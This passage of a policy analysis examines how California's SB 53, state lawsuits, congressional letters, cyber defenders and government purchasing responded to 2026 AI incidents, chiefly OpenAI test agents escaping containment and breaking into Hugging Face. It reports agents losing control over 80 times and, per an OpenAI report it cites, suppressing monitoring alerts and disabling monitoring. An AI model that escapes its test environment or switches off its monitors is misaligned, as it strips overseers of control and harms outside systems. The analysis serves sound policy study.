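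The California Governor's Office (2025) had described the state technology department's annual review as a way to keep SB 53 current, but the review does not have to cover the law's definition of an incident, so Newsom had to commission that work separately.

SB 53 may also have made some officials complacent. After the hack, reporters asked about Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and his office replied that he had signed SB 53. His 2024 veto message had argued that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security". The same worry applies to SB 53. The state was waiting for reports under that law, but the most serious known AI incident did not trigger one.

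### Letters from Congress

Congress responded to the break-in mainly by requesting information. On 3 August the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in demanding more information, including the incident logs (Representative Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). On 2 September Casar said OpenAI's reply was insufficient and did not include the logs (Representative Casar's office, 2026).

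Two senators took up the matter the following week. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked OpenAI why it had limited the outside investigation and gave it until 24 September to answer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its own report. He said he was acting on the report's findings, but he also cited the Anthropic researchers' warnings about extinction.

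A company does not have to answer a letter from a member of Congress. A committee can issue a subpoena, as Alabama's attorney general did, but these letters were only requests. They were useful mainly because they created a public record of what OpenAI had declined to release.

Congress also had bills it could have advanced. Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits, and the bipartisan draft from June would require frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Neither had become law by December, and White said Congress seemed unable to agree on how to balance safety and innovation. Newsom, a political opponent of the President, blamed him and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action. The United States did still lack a comprehensive AI law.

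California had moved further, but some state lawmakers wanted faster action. On 4 September Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had passed the country's main AI safety laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a voluntary safety pact among themselves, with outside verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

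### A failed channel and a fast response

Critics of SB 53 consider the case damning because the state had set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI behaviour, but the law did not require the year's most important news of such behaviour to go through it. The warnings from May and June stayed inside OpenAI. The public found out because the agents happened to attack a company that could detect them and was willing to say so publicly. Agents used the abandoned German website for weeks without any public disclosure. OpenAI also decided how much outside investigators could see, so lawmakers relied on an account that the company largely controlled.

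Defenders can point to how quickly California responded, since lawmakers often take years to address a new danger. Newsom signed two AI safety laws 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure and ordered a review of SB 53 nine days after that. By early December the state had detailed recommendations, a set of bills and an incoming governor who had promised to act. If the Legislature widens the definition of a reportable incident in 2027, it will have fixed a flaw about a year after its discovery, much as supporters of "trust, but verify" hoped.

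The defenders' account depends on publicity, which SB 53's incident reports do not provide. If the break-in had met the threshold, OpenAI could have complied by sending Cal OES a short confidential report. Widening the definition would give officials earlier and fuller information, but it would not recreate the public pressure that followed the Hugging Face disclosure unless the Legislature also required some of those reports to be public.

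## Can disclosed information make AI developers liable?

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. Defenders of transparency-only laws count on lawsuits like this one, because a judge can order a company to change its conduct even when the agency that receives its incident reports cannot. The evidence in such cases often comes from the company's own disclosures.

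### How a disclosure becomes evidence

Negligence is the most familiar basis for suing someone over an accident. The injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care and caused the injury by failing to do so. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the defendant could have foreseen. A company that has publicly warned of a danger will struggle to argue later that nobody could have predicted it.

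In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new coding model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies risks. OpenAI was in effect describing the model as capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm (Fortune, 2026). The victim of a later attack by an OpenAI model could use Altman's statement to show that the company understood the general danger, but it would not prove that staff knew a particular test was unsafe.

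Lawyers distinguish between actual knowledge, which is what a company knew, and constructive knowledge, which is what it should have known. In a case described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had both kinds of knowledge about ChatGPT's humanlike design, which they say encouraged people to use it instead of human support. The firm called the legal theories in the case untested.

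An admission made after the harm is less useful for proving that a developer knew of the danger beforehand. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over harm to a ChatGPT user, quotes OpenAI's later concession that its GPT-4o model had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". The concession helps show how the product behaved, but showing that OpenAI knew at the time requires other evidence. For that, the complaint cites a warning from the company's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

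A company's published policies can also help a court decide what reasonable care requires. A company that breaks its own policy is not automatically negligent, because the policy may demand more than the law does. But the company can hardly argue that a precaution is impractical after promising to take it. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI carries out safety measures that it has said are needed, including an earlier commitment to spend 20 per cent of its resources on safety research. If the plaintiff won, a court order would hold OpenAI to its own promises.

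The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires give lawyers more of this material. Suppose four developers say they cut off their test environments from the internet and a fifth does not. Someone harmed by the fifth developer's model could cite the other four frameworks to argue that the developer fell below the industry's normal standard.

### The state's case against OpenAI

Bonta, the California Attorney General, relied on two older and more general laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Blocking a road or polluting a river can be a public nuisance because it interferes with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers any computer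 connected to the internet.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and commercial arms. Bonta's allegations, which no court has yet tested, use disclosed information in four ways.

| What the state wants to prove | Information it relies on | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was foreseeable | OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | General warnings do not show that this test was likely to fail |
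| OpenAI knew its testing was unsafe | In the weeks before the attack there were signs that agents had left the test environment | Staff may have seen the signs without understanding them |
| OpenAI broke its own rules | Its internal policies on safeguards and monitoring | The policies may leave room for judgement |
| OpenAI misled the public | It gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight | Broad assurances are hard to prove false |

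The policies at issue include the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the early signs. The difference could matter a great deal, because staff who ignored a warning knew about the danger, while staff who missed it may only have been careless. The alert of 27 June is probably the state's best evidence of knowledge, because the staff on call saw it and decided to let the test continue.

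The two sides may also disagree about when OpenAI learned of the attack. Bonta alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. But in July OpenAI had announced that its own security team found the activity. If the case proceeds, each side can demand documents from the other, and internal messages could show who knew about the attack and when.

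Bonta also uses reports that OpenAI published after the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both reports support Bonta's claim that the danger continues, which he needs because he is asking the court to control what OpenAI does next, but neither can prove what OpenAI knew in July.

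### Remedies that SB 53 does not offer

California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The penalty could be small, depending on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one.

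The orders matter more because a judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments or monitor its agents continuously, which no official can do under SB 53. In that sense, the lawsuit seeks through the courts some of the power to act that California's lawmakers left out of the statute.

The complaint's first page does not list SB 53 as a basis for the case, and Xinhua describes only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was also unfair competition, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. That argument would be difficult to make about the break-in itself, because Cal OES had already said that it fell below the reporting threshold. It would be easier to make if OpenAI had failed to follow its published framework.

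The older Unfair Competition Law may also be stricter than SB 53 about misleading statements. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements, but under the older law the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, whatever the company intended.

The nuisance claim is less certain to succeed, though California's courts have accepted such claims over products before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a finding against three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Old company and trade association records helped prove that they knew. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers in 2021, holding that the state had extended nuisance law too far. Bonta's claim is also unusual because the experimental models were not on sale, and most of the harm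 he wants to prevent has not happened.

The case had barely begun by early December. Bonta defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, accusing OpenAI of ignoring "red flags", but *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported no new filing.

### Is it a defence that every company has the same problem?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since the break-in and to its stronger safeguards.

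The reply is accurate about the industry, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI's monitoring may also have been fairly typical. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

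Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but American courts do not treat it as conclusive. In the classic case, two tugboats lost their barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and so did not hear the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. That was a negligence case, whereas Bonta is claiming nuisance and unfair competition, but a judge could reason the same way when deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unfair.

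The reply could help the state, because OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if every major laboratory had identified the problem. The reply also does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on OpenAI's own statements and conduct.

Four days before Bonta filed his case, a coalition of campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups accuse the companies of continuing to build systems that they know they cannot control. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models.

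The groups rely heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that things will go very badly. They also cite a warning that Anthropic gave investors two days before the lawsuit, in documents for its planned share sale, that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies selling shares must disclose serious risks or face claims from investors, and the groups are using this required disclosure as evidence in a lawsuit brought under a different law.

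Remarks about the end of the world are dramatic but of limited use as evidence, because they do not identify an unsafe test or a missing safeguard and give a judge little help in writing an order. Bonta's case is narrower and stronger because he can point to specific warning signs in a particular month.

### What OpenAI told the investigators

The Attorney General's office announced its investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to Bonta, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", which gave only high-level descriptions of some incidents. He accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

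Yet Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Both allegations can be true, because a company can give a total without explaining the events behind it.

OpenAI may have discovered some of the incidents after its public reports, or defined incidents more broadly for investigators, so the gap between 27 and 80 does not prove deception. But if the figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents. The reporting law, SB 53, had produced no equivalent figure, and the state learned the larger number by using an older, general investigative power.

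The state can do little with the total, though, without the details. Eighty harmless escapes that staff stopped within minutes would call for a different response from 80 attacks on outside systems. Bonta argues that investigators need to know what went wrong to decide on "appropriate fixes". Unlike Cal OES, he could demand information and go to court, but he says he still could not get the full story in nearly seven weeks.

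### Obstacles for people who are harmed

Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of SB 53, so anyone else must sue under general law. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and can recover only what the company took, not damages. Someone injured by an AI system would usually have to claim negligence or a product defect.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, combines most of these theories. It contains ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Four concern deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and product liability account for two each, and the remaining two allege public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT" and wants Altman held personally liable. At least eight states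 were already suing OpenAI when California filed its case, but those lawsuits concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users, not agents that escaped from a test.

SB 53's incident reports are confidential, so a victim may never learn that a developer had reported the same fault months earlier. This makes it harder for a private plaintiff to start a case. Once a case is under way, however, the plaintiff can ask the developer for its copy of the report, which could badly damage the developer's defense by proving that it knew of the danger by a particular date. Even a confidential report therefore makes it legally riskier for a developer to carry on as before.

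The plaintiff must also show that the company's failure caused the harm. Hugging Face could do this fairly easily, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could have stopped the test in June. A hospital attacked by criminals who had used a commercial AI model would find it much harder, because it would have to trace the attack to that model and answer the argument that the criminals could have used a different one.

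Causation is hardest to prove when the company's only failure was not reporting a danger. If a developer illegally withheld an incident report and someone was later hurt, the victim would have to show that the report would have prevented the injury. The developer could argue that Cal OES had no authority to stop the model anyway. The state's lack of power to act therefore also weakens private lawsuits over concealment.

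### Lawsuits and catastrophes

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can sue sooner than a victim can because it can seek penalties or a court order without proving that anyone lost money. The known damage at Hugging Face was modest. According to the company, the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or applications. Bonta could therefore treat the break-in as a warning and ask for changes before anything worse happened.

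Even so, he filed the case almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI had released its Astra model in the meantime. A judge can issue temporary orders in an emergency, but a full trial may take years, by which time the models in dispute will be obsolete.

Liability may also do little to deter a catastrophe. If a company with $500 billion in assets caused $2 trillion in harm, it could pay at most a quarter of the damages. Insurance would normally help cover such losses, and insurers often require precautions before providing it. But according to Anthropic, the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. For the worst outcomes, an order that changes a company's behaviour before harm occurs is therefore more useful than a right to compensation.

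### Will developers become less candid?

Using disclosures in court gives companies a reason to disclose less. OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring contained the kind of information that other developers and governments need, and the state quoted it in a lawsuit within six weeks. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to write vaguer safety policies, investigate fewer minor failures, or have lawyers direct investigations so that the findings are harder to obtain.

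There is little evidence yet that this has happened. The threat of a lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from publishing its October report and its November research, both of which came out after Bonta had announced his investigation. But if Bonta's account of the subpoena is right, the company was more willing to publish findings on its own terms than to hand over detailed records. How it behaves now that the state has sued will be a better test.

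Hiding an incident is also risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a minor incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits, while hiding it would cost $40 million if outsiders found out. A developer that cared only about money would hide the incident if the chance of discovery was below 25 per cent. Subpoenas, audits and protection for employees who speak up all make discovery more likely.

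Governments can also reduce the legal risk of disclosure. California's rules of evidence prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. A similar rule might protect OpenAI's new safeguards, but probably not its published explanations of what went wrong. Congress went further for transport accidents, barring the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use the underlying facts, such as flight data and witness accounts.

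California could adopt the same approach for AI by barring plaintiffs from using the reports that developers send to Cal OES but letting them demand the original logs. This would suit SB 53's short reports, which are more useful for alerting officials than for proving a case. But California would also need to close the gap that LaRoche identified by requiring developers to preserve their logs. Otherwise, victims might have no other evidence to use.

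## Do warnings change how defenders prepare and what governments buy?

Lawsuits and new statutes work by changing what AI developers do. Supporters of transparency-only laws also count on people at risk to protect themselves and on governments to choose which AI systems they buy, neither of which requires developers to change. Cybersecurity is a good test of whether people at risk protect themselves, because in 2026 defenders had months of notice of a dangerous AI capability, and part of how they responded is on public record.

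### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, steal data or crash it. The software's maintainers fix it by releasing a patch, but users remain exposed until they install it. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and, to give defenders a head start, launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about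 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had until roughly the first half of 2027 at best.

After a month, the partners had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. But outsiders can check little of this. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without the results appearing in Anthropic's public records (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

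### What governments and banks did with the news

On the day Mythos launched, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks three days later. The following week, two British ministers wrote an open letter to businesses. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that government testers had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offense" than any model they had examined before. The Bank of England's governor also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, and the company agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

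Officials did not need any power over Anthropic to do this, and the banks responded. Large US banks were fixing some flaws in days that they might once have left for weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Mythos was particularly good at combining several minor weaknesses into a serious one, so banks could no longer leave the minor ones for later. Working faster meant that banks might have to take systems offline more often. US regulators paused their cybersecurity examinations so that banks could concentrate on patching, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*.

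Smaller US banks had a harder time because Mythos cost five times as much as Anthropic's best generally available model and they lacked the computing capacity to run it at scale. They relied on larger banks to tell them what to look for. Banks in the euro area had no access to Mythos in July, and talks between Brussels and Anthropic had stalled that spring. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told these banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (2026).

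The ECB then used its authority as a bank supervisor to request plans from the largest euro-area banks for patching faster, detecting intrusions and checking their technology suppliers. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave the heads of those banks until 31 October to submit them. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an existing EU law on the security of financial firms' computer systems. She also told banks to consider whether they had enough staff for faster patching, and postponed an annual survey by five months to free up some of their time.

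The European Systemic Risk Board published a warning about the same danger on the same day. The Board cannot give orders, but the ECB can, so this warning reached banks with a deadline. Other central banks were less demanding. *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* (Canepa, 2026) reports that the Bank of England preferred to share information with banks and avoid "issuing edicts", while the Federal Reserve's head of supervision favoured a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI. A bank can file a plan without carrying it out, so the ECB's deadline does not prove that security improved. Still, a government with no authority over a dangerous model may have authority over the organisations it threatens, as the ECB does over banks.

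### How many flaws did anyone fix?

The public record is most complete for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software itself, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the following totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
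| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Most of the possible flaws had not reached anyone who could fix them. Of the 6,009 that reviewers had confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was also holding many real ones because it lacked the capacity to report them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), the company described itself as "bottlenecked" by the number of people available to check findings.

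Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is the programme's most persistent critic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his November count from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication.

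The ledger's count of 217 fixes is almost certainly too low. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the ledger marks fewer of these flaws as fixed. Garrity's research also suggests an undercount. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

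His most striking claim, that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, has the same weakness. In September, Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. By November it listed 629, which is 208 more.

Even the higher figure means that maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. But more than half of the reports had been with maintainers for less than the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, since the ledger grew from about 2,300 reports in early September to 5,100 in early November. If all 629 patches were for the older reports, maintainers had patched about 27 per cent of those. They were still falling behind. At 208 patches every two months, they would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if no more arrived,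 although many of those will turn out not to need a patch.

### Did maintainers have the time?

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that much other software uses to transfer data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing, of which 34 were public by early November. Of those 34, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as real but minor, and had yet to assess the other 9. Someone had to read all 19 rejected reports to find out that they were wrong. In late October, curl began requiring people to submit reports of low and medium severity publicly because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources, according to Cornelißen. That saves Stenberg time, but attackers can read the public reports too.

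Curl may be an unusually hard target, because experts had examined it closely for years. Among findings rated by both Anthropic's model and maintainers, however, the model rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for a small team to decide what to fix first.

By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Other projects could have handled more reports than Anthropic's slow manual review let through. In October the company launched OSS Scanner for these projects. The free service sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that request them, which removes the delay at Anthropic but means maintainers must check the findings themselves. Anthropic recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with serious reports,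 and acknowledges that many are "already overwhelmed" (*OSS Scanner*, 2026).

Paid staff moved much faster. Business customers using another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to persuade someone else to fix it. The two sets of flaws may have differed in difficulty, but the gap suggests that early notice helps an organisation with a security team far more than it helps a volunteer.

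Defenders also have to install a patch once it exists, and Anthropic notes that a patch counted on its dashboard may not be widely installed. If maintainers fix a flaw in a week and a hospital takes three months to update its computers, attackers have most of those three months to study the patch and work out what flaw it fixes. The EU's cybersecurity agency told S&P Global that the usual ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate".

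### The attacks that followed

Defenders' head start seemed to be working at first. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

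On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, many of them designed for security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

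Glasswing was looking for flaws that nobody knew about, but most victims of these attacks appear to have had older problems, such as software they had not updated. Those problems could be found without a model, so it would be unfair to treat the attacks as a failure of Glasswing. Governments had been warning businesses since April that attacks would become faster, and the standard advice on patching and passwords is much older. The people who needed to act had the information and did not use it, much as donors had ignored the famine bulletins for Somalia.

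Money is one reason. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. Defenders are also less free to experiment than attackers, who do not care if an AI agent breaks something on the network. A hospital that lets an agent rewrite its settings might lose its patient records. The NCSC's David Chismon had predicted in September that this imbalance would lead to more attacks.

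Nobody can say how many attacks there would have been without the warnings. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities he attributed to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, so we can't tell from it whether Glasswing prevented much harm.

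### When the warning leaks

Early notice is most useful to defenders if attackers do not get it too. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and reported them privately, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). In October, news of the flaws spread before the patches were ready. Website owners then knew they were in danger but had no patch to install, and many feared that attackers would use AI to work out the flaws before one arrived.

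The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

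Public warning helped organisations that had staff on hand and a temporary measure they could take without serious loss. The BBC can restrict its website for a day, but a small online shop whose web developer left two years ago may not have known that it was using PHP, and it would have lost sales by closing. The leak also supports SB 53's confidentiality rule for incident reports, one of the law's more criticised features. California's lawmakers kept the reports confidential partly because disclosure could endanger the public, which is a good reason when a report describes an unpatched flaw but a weaker one after everyone has installed the fix.

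### Voluntary notice and legal notice

Anthropic gave the warnings about Mythos voluntarily, not under a reporting law. It had already discussed the model with US officials when it announced what Mythos could do. SB 53 did not require the company to offer banks early access or to tell Stenberg about flaws in curl, and Mythos had not caused a critical safety incident that Anthropic would have had to report. The quarterly summaries of internal use that the law requires might have mentioned the model's hacking ability, but those go to Cal OES in confidence.

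Defenders can use both general and specific warnings. News that a model can find thousands of flaws gives a bank reason to hire more people and patch faster, while a maintainer can use a report of a faulty line of code to see what to change. SB 53 could at most supply the general news. The specific reports came through coordinated disclosure, a long-standing custom in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

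Voluntary notice is weak because the company decides who gets it. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American firms, and some were also its customers or investors. Euro-area banks learned that the model existed but could not use it. The US government's warning was selective too, since Bessent and Powell briefed only a handful of bank chiefs in private. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* proposes formal procedures for such briefings. A less cautious developer might have told nobody. A law could help most in that case, by requiring developers to notify a cybersecurity agency when a model passes an agreed threshold for hacking ability. The agency would then need a way to reach thousands of small organisations that are not invited to Treasury meetings.

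### Governments as customers

A government with no power over AI developers can also respond to a warning by changing the terms on which it buys their systems. It can refuse to sign unless the supplier shares its test results, reports incidents within a day, keeps its logs and accepts cancellation if the model proves unsafe. Any of these terms would go further than SB 53. The contract binds the supplier, so the government does not have to pass a law, but a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

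California's Executive Order N-5-26 applies this approach to the state's own AI purchases. A governor can issue such an order without waiting for the Legislature, which makes purchasing one of the quicker responses available. The order affects only companies that want the state's business, and it cannot stop them from selling the same model to other customers.

In 2025, the White House budget office set rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. In April, it told agencies to protect government data and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier (memorandum M-25-22). A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, to keep monitoring it, and to stop using systems that do not comply. A third, M-26-04, issued in December, requires suppliers of large language models to meet standards of truthfulness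 and "ideological neutrality" and to provide documents describing the model and its acceptable uses.

These rules mainly address whether a system works properly for the agency that buys it, while the dangers that SB 53 covers mostly affect other people. A model that could help a criminal attack a power station might still summarise benefit claims accurately and pass all of a welfare agency's tests. For purchasing to reduce catastrophic risk, the buyer would have to reject a product that meets its own needs because of the harm it might do when someone else uses it. Few purchasing officers have a reason to do that unless a rule requires it.

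In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a buyer against a frontier developer, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits the company wanted to keep on military uses of its models. The label was not a response to a disclosed danger. Bloomberg reported that a federal appeals court declined, for the time being, to pause it in the same week that Bessent and Powell were urging banks to prepare for Mythos. Governments can evidently use their purchasing power to push developers towards fewer restrictions as well as more.

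On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

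Such a ban has the advantage of restricting the buyer, so it works even on a model that nobody can recall. But it would be harder to enforce than it sounds. A federal contractor might not run a Chinese model itself but write its software with a coding tool that does, and the contract would have to specify whether that counts. The ban wouldn't affect Airbnb unless it wanted federal work. The chairs' recommendation is also not binding, and it is based more on where the models come from than on a safety report about any one of them.

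None of these measures is a documented case of a government changing a purchase because a developer disclosed that its model was dangerous, which is the example defenders of transparency-only laws would need. The news about Mythos increased demand among private buyers, whereas those defenders expect such news to reduce it. Banks that learned how well Mythos could break into computer systems wanted to use it. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reports that BNP Paribas began working with the French developer Mistral on a European equivalent. A buyer who fears attack has good reason to want the most capable model available, so a frank disclosure of what a model can do may help to sell it.

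## Would powers to act have changed the outcome?

In the European Union, officials who receive a warning about an AI model can order its developer to act on it. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about three weeks earlier, so the Commission soon had a serious incident to use its new power on.

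### What the Commission can order

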